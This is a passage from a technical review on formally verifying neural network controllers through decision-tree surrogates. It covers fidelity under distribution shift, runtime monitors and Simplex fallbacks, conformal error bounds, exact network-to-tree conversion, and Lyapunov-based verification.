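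With its queries and keys reduced from 32 dimensions to four, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns but deviated considerably on new ones, which the original handled well. With eight dimensions, it did poorly on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original closed correctly. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified versions kept coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer ones needed for unfamiliar cases.

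The simplified version with one-hot attention erred in the other direction. It matched the original network on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so anyone who studied it would have overestimated the network. This error is more dangerous for verification, and it also occurs in the opening example, where the tree recovers from x = 4 but the network does not.

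Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger transformers trained to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. Simplified versions of these models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions. The gap was largest for predictions that depend on a precise rule, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the function. For repeated names, simplifying a single attention head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages, counting only characters that the original model predicted correctly.

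Some shifts produced little or no gap. There was no gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, possibly because human-written code contains other clues to the right bracket. In another task, which involved translating instructions into commands, there was no gap when a known verb appeared in new combinations, and only a small one when the sequences were longer than in training.

These results apply to extracted trees only by analogy, because the simplified models were not trees and their errors did not affect later inputs as a controller's errors do. The results still show that high agreement between the original and simplified models on familiar data does not determine how large the gap between them will be on other data, or which will do better there.

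### Evidence from controllers

Few studies of controllers measure how well an extracted tree matches its network on states unlike the training data. The pole-balancing study compares the tree and the network on recorded states. *ORCAID* (2026), which extracts rules from networks with continuous actions, reports the average squared difference between the rules' outputs and the network's on test data. It also mirrors some of the rules into symmetric situations and lets them override the network there. If performance improves, the network has a weakness in the mirrored region. This test can expose faults outside the region a rule came from, but it does not measure how closely the rules match the network there.

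Farooq and Iqbal note that the probabilities they computed for the drones assume starting positions chosen uniformly at random on the grid. Drones that start in a cluster, near the edge or in positions chosen by an adversary could be more or less safe. They add that a user can put another starting distribution into the model and verify the same trees again.

That second verification would update the results for the trees, but not the evidence that the trees match the networks. The error rate at each leaf and the behaviour of the neighbouring drones would still come from episodes with evenly spread starts. The researchers sorted the neighbours' situations into 48 types by region, crowding and distance, and four types never occurred in the episodes they used. Clustered starts might make those types common. To apply the new results to the networks, someone would have to measure fidelity again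 with the new starting positions, which requires only a simulator.

*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) illustrates which results depend on the data and which do not. An, Ding and Du extracted trees that choose temperature settings for a simulated office building. The teacher was a planner rather than a single network, and it tried random sequences of settings on a learned model of the building. Because the planner did not always choose the same setting in the same conditions, they ran it repeatedly and used its most frequent choice as the label.

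The planner took about half a second per decision, so covering all combinations of inputs even coarsely would have taken around 444 hours. An and colleagues instead sampled historical records and added a little noise. They kept the noise small enough that the samples differed less from one city's records than did the records of another city in the same climate zone. The training data deliberately excluded large shifts in the weather.

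They then checked three requirements. Under two of them, the chosen setting must be below the current temperature if a room is too warm and above it if the room is too cold. An algorithm checks these two rules leaf by leaf, using the whole range of inputs that reaches each leaf, so the result does not depend on the weather data. The tree for Pittsburgh, with 599 leaves, passed. The tree for Tucson, with 1,646, had 88 leaves that broke the rule for cold rooms, and the algorithm corrected them by changing each setting to the middle of the comfort range.

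The third requirement is that a comfortable room should stay comfortable, and the evidence for it is statistical. An and colleagues estimated the probability at 94.6% for Pittsburgh and 95.1% for Tucson, using the noisy historical samples and the learned model of the building. Different weather or an error in the model could change these figures, which cover only one 15-minute step. They argue that checking one step is equivalent to checking any number, but a state that leads to discomfort two steps later passes the one-step check. If the steps were independent, Pittsburgh's failure rate of 5.4% per step would give a 67% chance of at least one failure in five hours.

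The trees themselves control the building, so their safety does not depend on how closely they match the planner. The study does not report how closely they match it in states unlike the training data. It tests each tree only in the climate it was made for, so it does not show how the Pittsburgh tree would perform in Tucson.

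## Detecting a shift and restoring the guarantee

A proof about a controller rests on stated assumptions, and software can check many of them while the plant runs. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed turning a proof's conditions into guards that trigger a safe action when an input violates them. The drone study, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, also recommends combining verification with monitoring. Engineers can build in some tolerance for a shift beforehand, or repeat the extraction and the proof with data from the new conditions.

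### Checking the assumptions at every step

Suppose a network controls the plant x' = 1.2x + u, where the motor can push with a force of at most 1 and gusts change x by up to 0.1 per step. The surrogate tree outputs −0.7x when x is between −1 and 1, and a full push towards zero otherwise. In a large sample of states, the network's action was always within 0.3 of the tree's. If that limit and the gust limit hold everywhere, every state less than 3 from zero eventually returns to within about 0.8 of zero. The proof therefore relies on three assumptions that a monitor can check: the state is less than 3 from zero, the plant follows the model to within 0.1, and the network's action is within 0.3 of the tree's.

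The easiest check is whether the state is inside the interval, and it detects a start at x = 4 on the first reading. But it is a poor way to detect a change in the plant, because the state may stay inside the interval until no controller can bring it back.

The monitor checks the model by comparing each new state with the prediction 1.2x + u. Its alarm comes one step late because the plant has to move first. Suppose the motor weakens to a quarter of its strength on a day without gusts, and the network outputs −0.7x near zero, as the tree does. A deviation of 0.1 then grows by 2.5% per step. After 27 steps it is just under 0.2, and the next state differs from the prediction by more than 0.1, which raises the alarm. There is still time to react, because the weakened motor can hold any state within 1.25 of zero, but an alarm at a deviation of 3 would come too late.

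Some changes raise no alarm, and none is needed because the proof covers any disturbance within the limit, whatever its cause. For example, if the growth factor rises to 1.25, the mismatch without gusts is 0.05|x|, which stays within the limit for deviations up to 2.

Sensor faults are a more serious gap. If the sensor always reads too high by b, the mismatch is only 0.2b, so a bias of 0.5 does not exceed the alarm limit of 0.1 and goes unnoticed. Random sensor errors of up to 0.1 would force the engineer to raise the limit to 0.32, and a bias of 1.6 could then go unnoticed. A second, independent sensor is a better safeguard.

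The monitor can also compute the tree's action at every step, compare it with the network's, and raise an alarm before a mismatched action reaches the plant. If the network outputs 0 at x = 2.5, where the tree outputs −1, the monitor can block that action even though the sample contained no such state. This comparison is useful when the evidence that the tree matches the network comes from samples, but it adds little when a solver has computed the worst-case gap between their actions over the whole verified set.

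The software can also restrict the network's action to within 0.3 of the tree's. The controller then always acts as the tree plus a disturbance of at most 0.3, so the proof no longer depends on measured fidelity. The restriction changes the network's action wherever it differs from the tree's by more than 0.3, even where the network's action is better. If the actions are discrete, the software must use the tree's action except in states where the proof allows more than one.

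In many systems, a monitor cannot directly observe whether an assumption holds, so it has to estimate the probability that it does. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland et al., 2021) tested this approach on a simulated mountain car and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. For the car, one monitor kept many guesses about the starting position and sensor errors, weighted them by how well they explained the readings, and reported the share of the total weight that belonged to guesses inside the verified set. Another monitor checked whether the last six readings were consistent with the model. The two results were multiplied to give an overall confidence that the proof applied.

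When the assumptions failed, only 18% of the car's runs and 6% of the underwater vehicle's stayed safe, so a violated assumption was a strong sign that a run would be unsafe. Recognising a violation was harder. A monitor can be scored by how often it gives a randomly chosen safe case a higher confidence than an unsafe one, and guessing would score 50%. The car's two monitors scored 70% and 67%, and their product scored 78%. For the underwater vehicle, the product scored 82%, barely more than the better monitor's 80%.

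A monitor can also repeat part of the proof as the plant runs. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) does this for certificates, such as Lyapunov functions, that are neural networks. Verifying such a certificate over the whole state space can be too slow, so the monitor verifies it only over a limited lookahead horizon.

### Handing over to a fallback controller

An alarm is useful only if a safe fallback can take over. The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches from a capable but unproven controller to a simpler, verified one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for systems whose learned components are too complex to verify fully.

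The fallback needs its own region of attraction, or at least a proven set of states that it can bring back, and the switch must happen while the state is still inside. In the example, the surrogate tree can serve as the fallback. With gusts of up to 0.1, it brings back every state less than 4.5 from zero. Switching at 4.5 would be too late, because a faulty network that pushes away from zero at full strength can move a state of 3 to 1.2 × 3 + 1 + 0.1 = 4.7 in one step. To be safe against any single action, the monitor has to switch once the deviation exceeds 2.83. Alternatively, it can predict the result of each action the network proposes and reject the action if the next state could lie outside the fallback's region, which lets the network keep control for longer.

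Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a real pendulum on a rotating arm. A network with 128 hidden units balanced the pendulum, and a linear controller was the fallback. They approximated the fallback's region of attraction by the ellipsoid xᵀPx < 1. The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds, twice as often as the controller, and switched to the fallback when xᵀPx reached 1. It returned control to the network only when the value fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching between the two. The monitor also checked that the network's outputs arrived on time. In one test, a strong push led the network towards instability, and the fallback recovered the pendulum.

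Nesti and colleagues explain that a guarantee would require predicting the state one step ahead, and the jump to 4.7 shows why. They left out this prediction because computing time was tightly limited and their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region. To test the ellipsoid, they ran simulations from points on its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the fallback recovered the system in every simulation. They note that such sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

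The fallback's proof also depends on a model of the plant, so it may no longer hold if the alarm came from a mismatch with that model. Without gusts, for example, the tree can hold every state less than 5 from zero when the motor is at full strength, but only those less than 1.25 from zero when it is at a quarter of its strength. Engineers should therefore verify the fallback for larger disturbances and faults than those used to verify the main controller, and set the switching threshold accordingly.

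*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes a method that overrides the learned controller in a finite set of state regions, chosen before deployment, instead of using a separate fallback. The overrides remove faults that verification has found, but they are fixed and cannot respond to a change in the plant. Methods that block unsafe actions as they arise can respond to such a change, but Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated them mainly in small problems with discrete states.

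### Bounding the surrogate's error with conformal prediction

Engineers can also allow for some shift before deployment. The starting point is conformal prediction, the argument about ranks that Geng and colleagues used to widen reachable sets. For a tree and a network, it works like this:

1. Draw 999 random starting states from the expected distribution.
2. From each, run the network and the tree separately, and record the largest distance between their trajectories. Call this the run's score.
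3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest.
4. Widen the tree's reachable sets by that distance.

If a new run comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places among the recorded scores. So with a probability of at least 90%, its score is no larger than the 900th and the network's whole trajectory lies inside the widened sets.

Using one score for the whole run needs far less data than an earlier method, which bounded the error separately for each variable and time step and then combined the bounds. For a simulated drone with 12 state variables and 100 steps, the earlier method would have needed at least 24 million runs for a 99.99% guarantee, while *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) used 20,000.

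The 90% is an average over all the sets of runs an engineer might have recorded, and the true probability for a particular set can be lower. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, calculate that with 100 runs and a 95% target, the true probability falls below 95% in 43.6% of cases. An engineer can guard against this by using a higher-ranked score as the bound. With 59 runs, for example, the largest score gives a bound that holds for at least 95% of new runs, with 95% confidence.

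### Allowing for a shift of a chosen size

The ranking argument fails if new runs come from a different distribution. Hashemi and colleagues restore the guarantee by choosing in advance the largest shift it must cover. If the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is at most τ, the probability of any event changes by at most τ. To guarantee 90% after the shift, the engineer must therefore use a bound that held with probability 90% + τ before it.

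Suppose half of the 999 scores exceed 0.1, a quarter exceed 0.2, an eighth exceed 0.3, and so on. The table shows how the error bound grows when the target stays at 90%. (The formula that Hashemi and colleagues use adds a small correction, which raises each rank by one.)

| Allowed shift τ | Rank of the score used | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 950 | 0.43 |
| 0.08 | 980 | 0.56 |
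| 0.09 | 990 | 0.66 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | None, since there are only 999 scores |

If the tree's reachable sets extend to 0.6 from zero and states are safe up to 1.2, the proof allows for an error of 0.6. The safety claim for the network then holds with 90% probability, as long as the shift is at most about 0.084.

More data would not remove the limit at 0.10. A shift of that size could mean one run in ten starts in conditions where the network behaves in a completely new way, and the recorded scores give no information about those runs. The shift must be smaller than the permitted failure rate, so a 99% guarantee holds only for shifts of less than 0.01.

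The method also works with other measures of shift, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A large enough sample can cover any finite shift under that measure, but the divergence is infinite if the new conditions produce runs that were impossible under the old ones.

Hashemi and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems with added noise. Their surrogate was a neural network that predicted whole trajectories, but the argument also applies to trajectories computed with a tree. For a drone with a neural controller, they set the guarantee at 80% and allowed for a shift of 0.15. The ordinary error bound held in only 70.9% of the shifted runs, while the bound that included this allowance held in 88.6%. The drone's widened reachable sets contained every test trajectory even without the allowance, because they were already larger than necessary. The allowance mattered more for an unstable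 oscillator with a 77% guarantee, where the sets contained 56.5% of the trajectories without it and 95.9% with it.

In these tests, Hashemi and colleagues knew that the shift was within the allowance because they had estimated it from 300,000 trajectories. Before deployment, an engineer has to guess how large the shift will be. Operating data can later show that the guess was too low. For instance, if the share of runs that start in a particular leaf region has changed by more than τ, the total variation distance is larger than τ. Similar shares don't prove that the distance is within τ, because the runs may differ in other ways.

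A better choice of score sometimes avoids the need for an allowance. Huang and colleagues measure how far the plant departs from a model's prediction, given the actual starting state and actions. If the model is accurate, this error comes almost entirely from noise in the plant, so new starting states or a new controller hardly affect it. In their tests, the resulting sets still contained more than 99% of trajectories on average after such changes, whereas sets calibrated directly on the states lost coverage. This method handles uncertainty about the plant, but the distance between a tree and a network depends on which states they visit, so bounding that distance after a shift still requires an allowance or new data.

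### Extracting a tree that survives a shift

The methods so far leave the tree as it is. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, instead train the surrogate to stay faithful when the data change. In their example, x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data, and the original model tests whether x₂ ≥ 0. A surrogate that tests whether x₁ ≥ 0 agrees perfectly with the model on these data, but its agreement can drop to chance if the two variables become independent.

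Write B for the original model, E for the surrogate and Δ for a set of possible changes to the input. Ordinary extraction minimises the average disagreement between E(x) and B(x) on the training data. Lakkaraju and colleagues minimise the average of

max over δ in Δ of loss(E(x + δ), B(x + δ))

where the loss measures disagreement. Each training point therefore counts at its worst nearby change. They choose Δ so that a few variables change at once, each by a limited amount. In the example, changing x₂ alone exposes the surrogate's mistake.

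Trees and rule sets have no gradient, so the program samples several changes and queries the original model at each. A rule counts as wrong at a training point if any of these changes makes the original model's output differ from the rule's. This is stricter than the formula, because after the change another rule might apply and give the right output.

Any decision tree can be converted into a rule set. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested rule sets on records of bail decisions, school performance and diabetes diagnoses. They extracted each rule set from a five-layer network using data from one state, school district or county, then measured its fidelity to the network on data from another. The ordinary rule sets came from an earlier method, MUSE.

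| Data | Ordinary rules: old data, new data | Robust rules: old data, new data | Robust rules for each cluster: old data, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 75%, 59% | 64%, 61% | 82%, 77% |
| School | 66%, 51% | 65%, 63% | 73%, 71% |
| Health | 79%, 61% | 73%, 69% | 84%, 78% |

A single robust rule set lost between 1 and 11 percentage points of fidelity on familiar data and gained between 2 and 12 on the new data. On the bail records, it lost 11 points and gained only 2. Dividing the data into clusters and extracting a robust rule set for each gave higher fidelity on both kinds of data.

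These were single predictions, but for a controller, shifting individual states is not enough, because a change in the plant also changes which states follow one another. A natural extension would be to run DAgger or VIPER in several simulators with different starting states, motor strengths and growth factors. The result would still depend on whether those simulators included the change that later occurred. Even the best fidelity in the table is also far too low for a proof about a tree to apply to the network it was extracted from.

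### Extracting and verifying again

When alarms persist, the remaining option is to collect data in the new conditions. The monitor and fallback make this safer, but the fallback will stop the network from reaching some of the states that matter. The network can still label any recorded state afterwards, including those the fallback visited, which reduces this problem. Keeping the old data in the training set helps prevent the new tree from losing fidelity in the old conditions.

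A new tree is not always necessary. How much of the old proof survives depends on what changed.

| Change | Still valid | Must be redone |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states have new frequencies but stay in the verified set | Proofs for every state in the set, and the computed worst-case gap | Fidelity, conformal bounds and computed probabilities |
| Some starting states lie outside the set | Results for the old set | Reachable sets from the new starts, and the gap over any new states |
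| The plant exceeds the model's error bound | The tree's leaf regions and the computed gap | Stability and safety proofs, and conformal bounds |
| Someone retrains the network | Proofs about the tree alone | The gap, fidelity and conformal bounds |
| Someone extracts a new tree | The model and its error bound | Proofs about the tree, and every comparison with the network |

If only the starting distribution changes, recalibrating takes just 59 runs of the tree and the network from the new starts. The largest distance between their trajectories then gives the 95% bound described above. As long as the new conditions last, the engineer no longer has to assume how large the shift is.

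If the plant changes, the old Lyapunov function may still work, and checking a given function is easier than finding one. Suppose the growth factor in the example rises to 1.3. In the tree's middle leaf, the closed loop without disturbances becomes x' = 0.6x, so V(x) = x² still decreases. A solver's limit of 0.3 on the gap between the tree and the network would also remain valid, because it does not involve the plant. Repeating the calculation with the same gusts shows that the network now brings back only states less than 2 from zero, down from 3, and these settle within about 1 of zero, up from 0.8.

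If the new proof fails, the engineer can retrain the tree on the verifier's counterexamples, as VESPA does. This suits a tree that will run the plant itself. If the network will stay in control, the engineer must also retrain the network, then repeat the extraction and comparison.

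## Choosing between a surrogate, an exact conversion and direct verification

An engineer who relies on a surrogate tree has to compare it with the network again every time the network is retrained. The comparison is unnecessary if the tree is exactly equivalent to the network, if the proof is about the network itself, or if the controller that runs the plant is simple enough to verify without a surrogate.

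### Converting the network exactly

A ReLU network is linear in pieces, so a tree can reproduce it exactly if its tests can use weighted sums of the state variables. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, give an algorithm for networks that compute a score for each action and choose the highest. It builds the tree from the root downwards and keeps track of the set of states that reach each node:

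1. Go through the network's units layer by layer. If a unit is on for some states in the node's set and off for others, split the node where the unit switches.
2. Once no unit switches inside the set, every score is a linear formula there. If two actions can each have the highest score, split the node where their scores are equal.
3. If one action has the highest score throughout the set, make the node a leaf with that action.

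Before each split, a linear program checks that both sides contain at least one state, so the tree never includes branches that no state can reach.

Their worked example has one hidden unit and three actions. The unit outputs z = max(0, x₁), and actions 1, 2 and 3 have scores 0.001, 0 and z. The root splits at x₁ = 0. Below that, z is 0 and action 1 always has the highest score, so this side is a leaf. Above it, z equals x₁, and the node splits again at x₁ = 0.001, with action 1 below and action 3 above. The finished tree has three leaves and shows that the network never chooses action 2.

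The same method works on the capped network for the plant x' = 1.2x + u, which misled its surrogate tree two sections ago. The network's formula is

u = 0.7 × (1 − max(0, x + 1) + max(0, x − 1))

The controller outputs a number instead of choosing among actions, so the tree splits only on whether units are on, and each leaf keeps a linear formula. The root splits at x = −1. Below −1, the unit max(0, x − 1) is always off, so this side is a leaf with u = 0.7. The other side splits at x = 1 into leaves with u = −0.7x and u = −0.7.

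In the right-hand leaf, the closed loop is x' = 1.2x − 0.7, which has an equilibrium at x = 3.5. A state between 1 and 3.5 moves closer to zero, and a state above 3.5 moves away. The function V(x) = x² therefore proves convergence from every start within 3.5 of zero, and the tree shows that starts farther away do not converge. The tree extracted from samples had only the middle leaf. Exact conversion finds the cap in the network's weights and uses no samples.

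### What exactness costs

The main cost is the size of the tree. With d state variables, a layer of n units can cut a region into at most

1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n. Chang and colleagues prove that the number of nodes is at most the product of these sums over the hidden layers, times 2ᵐ for m actions. For a mountain car network with two layers of 32 units, this gives about 2.2 million nodes, compared with 2⁶⁴ combinations of units that are on or off. A cart-pole network of the same size has four state variables instead of two, and the bound rises to almost 7 billion. The bound is polynomial in the width of the layers, but its degree grows with the number of state variables and layers.

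Chang and colleagues converted each network they tested to a tree in less than 60 seconds. They then verified the networks and the trees with the same solver, enclosing the reachable states in a new box after every one or two steps. The trees were up to 21 times faster to verify on the mountain car over 200 steps, and up to twice as fast on the cart-pole over 25 steps. Trees are faster to verify because they need fewer constraints. In the example with three actions, the network's constraints include an extra unknown, z, and several conditions that link it to x₁, while the tree's constraints involve only x₁ and the action.

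Long horizons remained difficult to verify. When the solver had to consider all the steps at once, verifying a mountain car network with a single hidden unit took more than 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours) beyond 38 steps. Verifying its three-leaf tree took that long beyond 64 steps. These proofs covered only starting positions between −0.11 and −0.10. On the cart-pole, the solver could not finish in time beyond ten steps for either the networks or the trees. Exact conversion ensures that the tree behaves identically to the network, but the solver still has to account for the plant's equations and every sequence of actions.

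An exact tree also loses some of the usual advantages of decision trees. Its tests are oblique, so its leaf regions are generally not boxes, and it may be too large for anyone to read. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) describes exact trees for a single building's heating controller, with 2,703 and 8,648 decision nodes, as far from explainable.

### Proving stability of the network itself

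In 2018, Bastani and colleagues tried a cell-by-cell check on the cart-pole that covered almost nothing. But researchers can now prove stability for some neural controllers directly, by training a Lyapunov function together with the controller and then checking that function with a network verifier.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use a function V that is either quadratic or a neural network. In both cases its form guarantees that it is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so only the decrease remains to be proved. They choose a box B, a level ρ and a small positive constant κ. For every state x in the box with V(x) < ρ, the verifier must show that the next state x' is also in the box and that

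V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

Trajectories that start in the box with V below ρ then never leave this set, and they converge to the target.

Older methods required V to decrease throughout the box, even at states the final result would not cover. For the capped network and a box from −4 to 4, that requirement fails because V(x) = x² increases at states beyond 3.5. With ρ = 3.4², the newer condition excludes those states and holds for κ = 0.01. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, Yang and colleagues could always find violations of the older condition during training, but they obtained a proof with the newer one.

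To check the condition, the verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on how much V falls anywhere in a box. If the bound is too low, branch-and-bound splits the box and repeats the calculation on each piece. Between 1 and 3.4, the capped network's action is −0.7, so the next state lies between 0.5 and 3.38. Combining the smallest current state with the largest next state gives a lower bound of 1² − 3.38², or about −10.4, which is too low to prove that V falls. On the shorter piece from 1 to 1.4, the next state is at most 0.98, so V falls by at least 1² − 0.98², or about 0.04. Eighteen such pieces cover the range from 1 to 3.4. They get shorter towards 3.5, where V barely falls.

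The verifier α,β-CROWN needs fewer pieces because it replaces these crude ranges with linear bounds. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, the verifier can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

States near the target are a problem for a different reason. Within 1 of zero, the capped network halves the state at every step, and the crude bounds work only on pieces whose upper end is less than twice their lower end. Ten pieces cover the states from 1 down to 0.001, but no finite number reaches zero. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) therefore leave a small neighbourhood of the target out of the check in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*. They note that this can give practical stability under suitable conditions but does not establish asymptotic stability. Adding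 a separate proof near the target can establish it.

### How the training shapes the result

Yang and colleagues train the controller and V with counterexamples. A program follows the gradient to find states where V does not decrease, adds them to the training data and adjusts both functions. This search is faster than the verifier, so the verifier has to run only after training.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli report that training the controller and V together from random weights often fails. They first train the controller to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, a classical controller computed from the linearised plant, then train V for that controller, and only then train the two together. Bastani and colleagues' stable cart-pole tree was also trained to imitate a classical controller. Results like Ledesma Martin and Pauli's show that engineers can produce a network with a stability proof,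 but they don't establish that a network already trained for high reward is stable, and a search for a Lyapunov function for such a network may fail.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, depend less on the starting point. Their method, for continuous time, trains V to resemble a Zubov function. This is a function W that is zero at the target, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region of attraction, and approaches 1 at the region's border. It satisfies

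∇W(x) · f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x))

where f gives the closed loop's rate of change and Ψ is positive except at the target. The closed loop ẋ = −x + x³, which served earlier to illustrate sum-of-squares proofs, has a simple solution. W(x) = x² satisfies the equation with Ψ(x) = 2x², and it reaches 1 at x = −1 and x = 1, the exact limits of the region of attraction.

During training, the program uses the current estimate of W to sample both states that are probably inside the region and states near or beyond its border. Random sampling would rarely find both kinds in higher dimensions. On the cart-pole, the final region filled less than 1% of the training box. Li and colleagues obtained regions with 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. Where they could complete a formal proof, verification was 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear equations.

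### The size of system these proofs can handle

The table shows how long Yang and colleagues needed to verify their trained controllers. When the controller cannot measure the full state, a second network estimates it, and the estimation errors count as additional variables.

| System | Variables | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 seconds |
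| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Quadrotor with a distance sensor | 8 | 8.9 hours |

The pendulum's motor could produce at most one third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. Earlier studies allowed more than eight times the holding torque, which makes the task much easier.

Yang and colleagues describe these dimensions as moderate and name the number of variables as the main obstacle. They also found that the software for an earlier method had skipped part of the box on a six-variable aircraft model, so its proof did not cover every state, even though it was about the right object. The corrected software could no longer complete the proof.

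Training can make networks easier to verify. Certified training adjusts the networks to improve the bounds that the verifier α,β-CROWN computes, which is possible because those bounds are differentiable. The α,β-CROWN tutorial reports that a quadrotor model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

Lyapunov stability of a quadrotor has also become a benchmark for network verifiers. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) used shallow controllers, quadratic Lyapunov functions and the quadrotor's equations. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces those equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. Applying a proof for this version to the quadrotor itself requires a bound on the approximation error, just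 as applying a proof about a tree to the network it was extracted from does.

When the certificate V is a neural network, the verifier has to analyse it too. Marzari and colleagues therefore conclude that learned certificates shift the burden of verification but don't remove it.

### Checking single decisions against a proven envelope

A network can sometimes be proved safe without following its trajectories. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from a control envelope, which specifies the permitted actions in each state. A theorem prover establishes that any controller that stays inside the envelope is safe indefinitely. A network verifier then checks that the network always chooses a permitted action.

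Suppose the state of the plant x' = 1.2x + u must stay within 3 of zero. The envelope permits an action u if |1.2x + u| ≤ 3. From any state in this range, the capped network's action leads to a next state at most 1.2 × 3 − 0.7 = 2.9 from zero. The envelope therefore permits all the network's actions in this range, and a state that starts in the range never leaves it.

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to a car that must not hit the car ahead. The car may always brake fully, and it may choose other accelerations when the distance and relative speed meet certain conditions. The network can then learn to drive smoothly within those limits. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, they proved safety over unlimited time in some scenarios and found all the regions with counterexamples in others. The conditions that define the permitted actions often multiply variables together, which ordinary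 network verifiers do not support, so they also developed a way to break these conditions into linear checks.

A surrogate tree with a computed worst-case gap δ is in effect a narrow control envelope, because it permits only actions within δ of the tree's. A control envelope can be wide enough to permit any safe action, so the network doesn't have to resemble a particular controller. But someone has to find the envelope and prove it safe. This is realistic for well-studied problems such as car following, where control engineers have already done much of the work, but harder for a new machine.

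### Building a controller that is easy to verify

An engineer can deploy a simple controller instead of analysing a complicated one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys the general case for doing so. On many prediction tasks, several models perform almost equally well, so one can choose an interpretable model with little or no loss of accuracy. Vidal and Ferry also quote Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who advocate interpretable models and write that "understandable models have understandable flaws." They count surrogate models among the explanations added to a model afterwards, and warn that such explanations can be misleading or unstable.

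For controllers, this supports letting the extracted tree control the plant, so that its fidelity to the network no longer matters. The Rashomon effect, a problem for surrogates, is then an advantage, because the engineer can choose whichever of the equally accurate models is easiest to verify. But a small tree does not always perform as well as a network, as VIPER's result on LunarLander showed.

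Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, still train a network but restrict what it can learn. They divide the states into a grid of boxes. The network receives only the borders of the box that contains the current state, and outputs the coefficients of a linear formula for the action. Every state in a box therefore uses the same formula. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can train this network, and a program then reads off one formula per box.

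In their example, the plant is ẋ₁ = x₂ − x₁³ and ẋ₂ = u, and the grid has four boxes. After training, u ≈ −0.30 − 1.90x₁ − 1.94x₂ in the box where both variables are positive, and u ≈ −0.17 − 1.74x₁ − 1.82x₂ in the box where both are negative. The trained controller is equivalent to a decision tree with linear leaves whose borders were fixed before training, so existing tools for piecewise systems can compute the reachable sets.

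These controllers performed about as well as ordinary networks in the tests and were up to 438 times faster to verify. On a task with 12 state variables, the analysis covered up to seven times as many steps as existing tools could. The main weakness is the grid, because splitting the range of each of 12 variables in half already gives 4,096 boxes. A stability proof also has to account for jumps in the action between boxes.

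The dtControl tool is for engineers who already have a safe controller. Synthesis programs can compute one from a model of the plant by dividing the states into a grid and finding the safe actions in each cell. The result is a long table, which dtControl converts into a decision tree that represents it exactly. Tree learning normally allows some errors on the training data, but here any error could break the safety guarantee, so dtControl keeps splitting until every leaf is correct.

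The table often permits several actions in a cell, and dtControl uses this to make the tree smaller. Suppose the actions for x' = 1.2x + u are −1, 0 and 1, and the state must stay between −3 and 3. Action 0 is safe for states between −2.5 and 2.5, −1 for states above −1.67, and 1 for states below 1.67. A tree that records all the permitted actions for each state needs five leaves. dtControl instead assigns each state whichever of its permitted actions is most common in the table. In this example, it assigns 0 between −2.5 and 2.5, 1 below that range and −1 above it, so the tree needs three leaves.

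Ashok and colleagues reduced the heating controller the most. It regulates ten rooms with heaters in two of them. Its table had 52,488 state-action pairs, and the new method reduced the tree to three decision nodes. The tree tests the temperature in only two rooms, so the other eight need no sensors. A small tree for a cruise controller showed the car slowing down when the car ahead was far away, which exposed a fault in the model of the plant. Five of the eight case studies where the table allowed a choice of actions gave trees with fewer than ten decision nodes.

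This approach uses no neural network and no sampling, and the original guarantee carries over unchanged. It requires a plant simple enough for a program to compute a safe action in every cell, and engineers often turn to reinforcement learning because they cannot compute those actions.

### Which approach suits which problem

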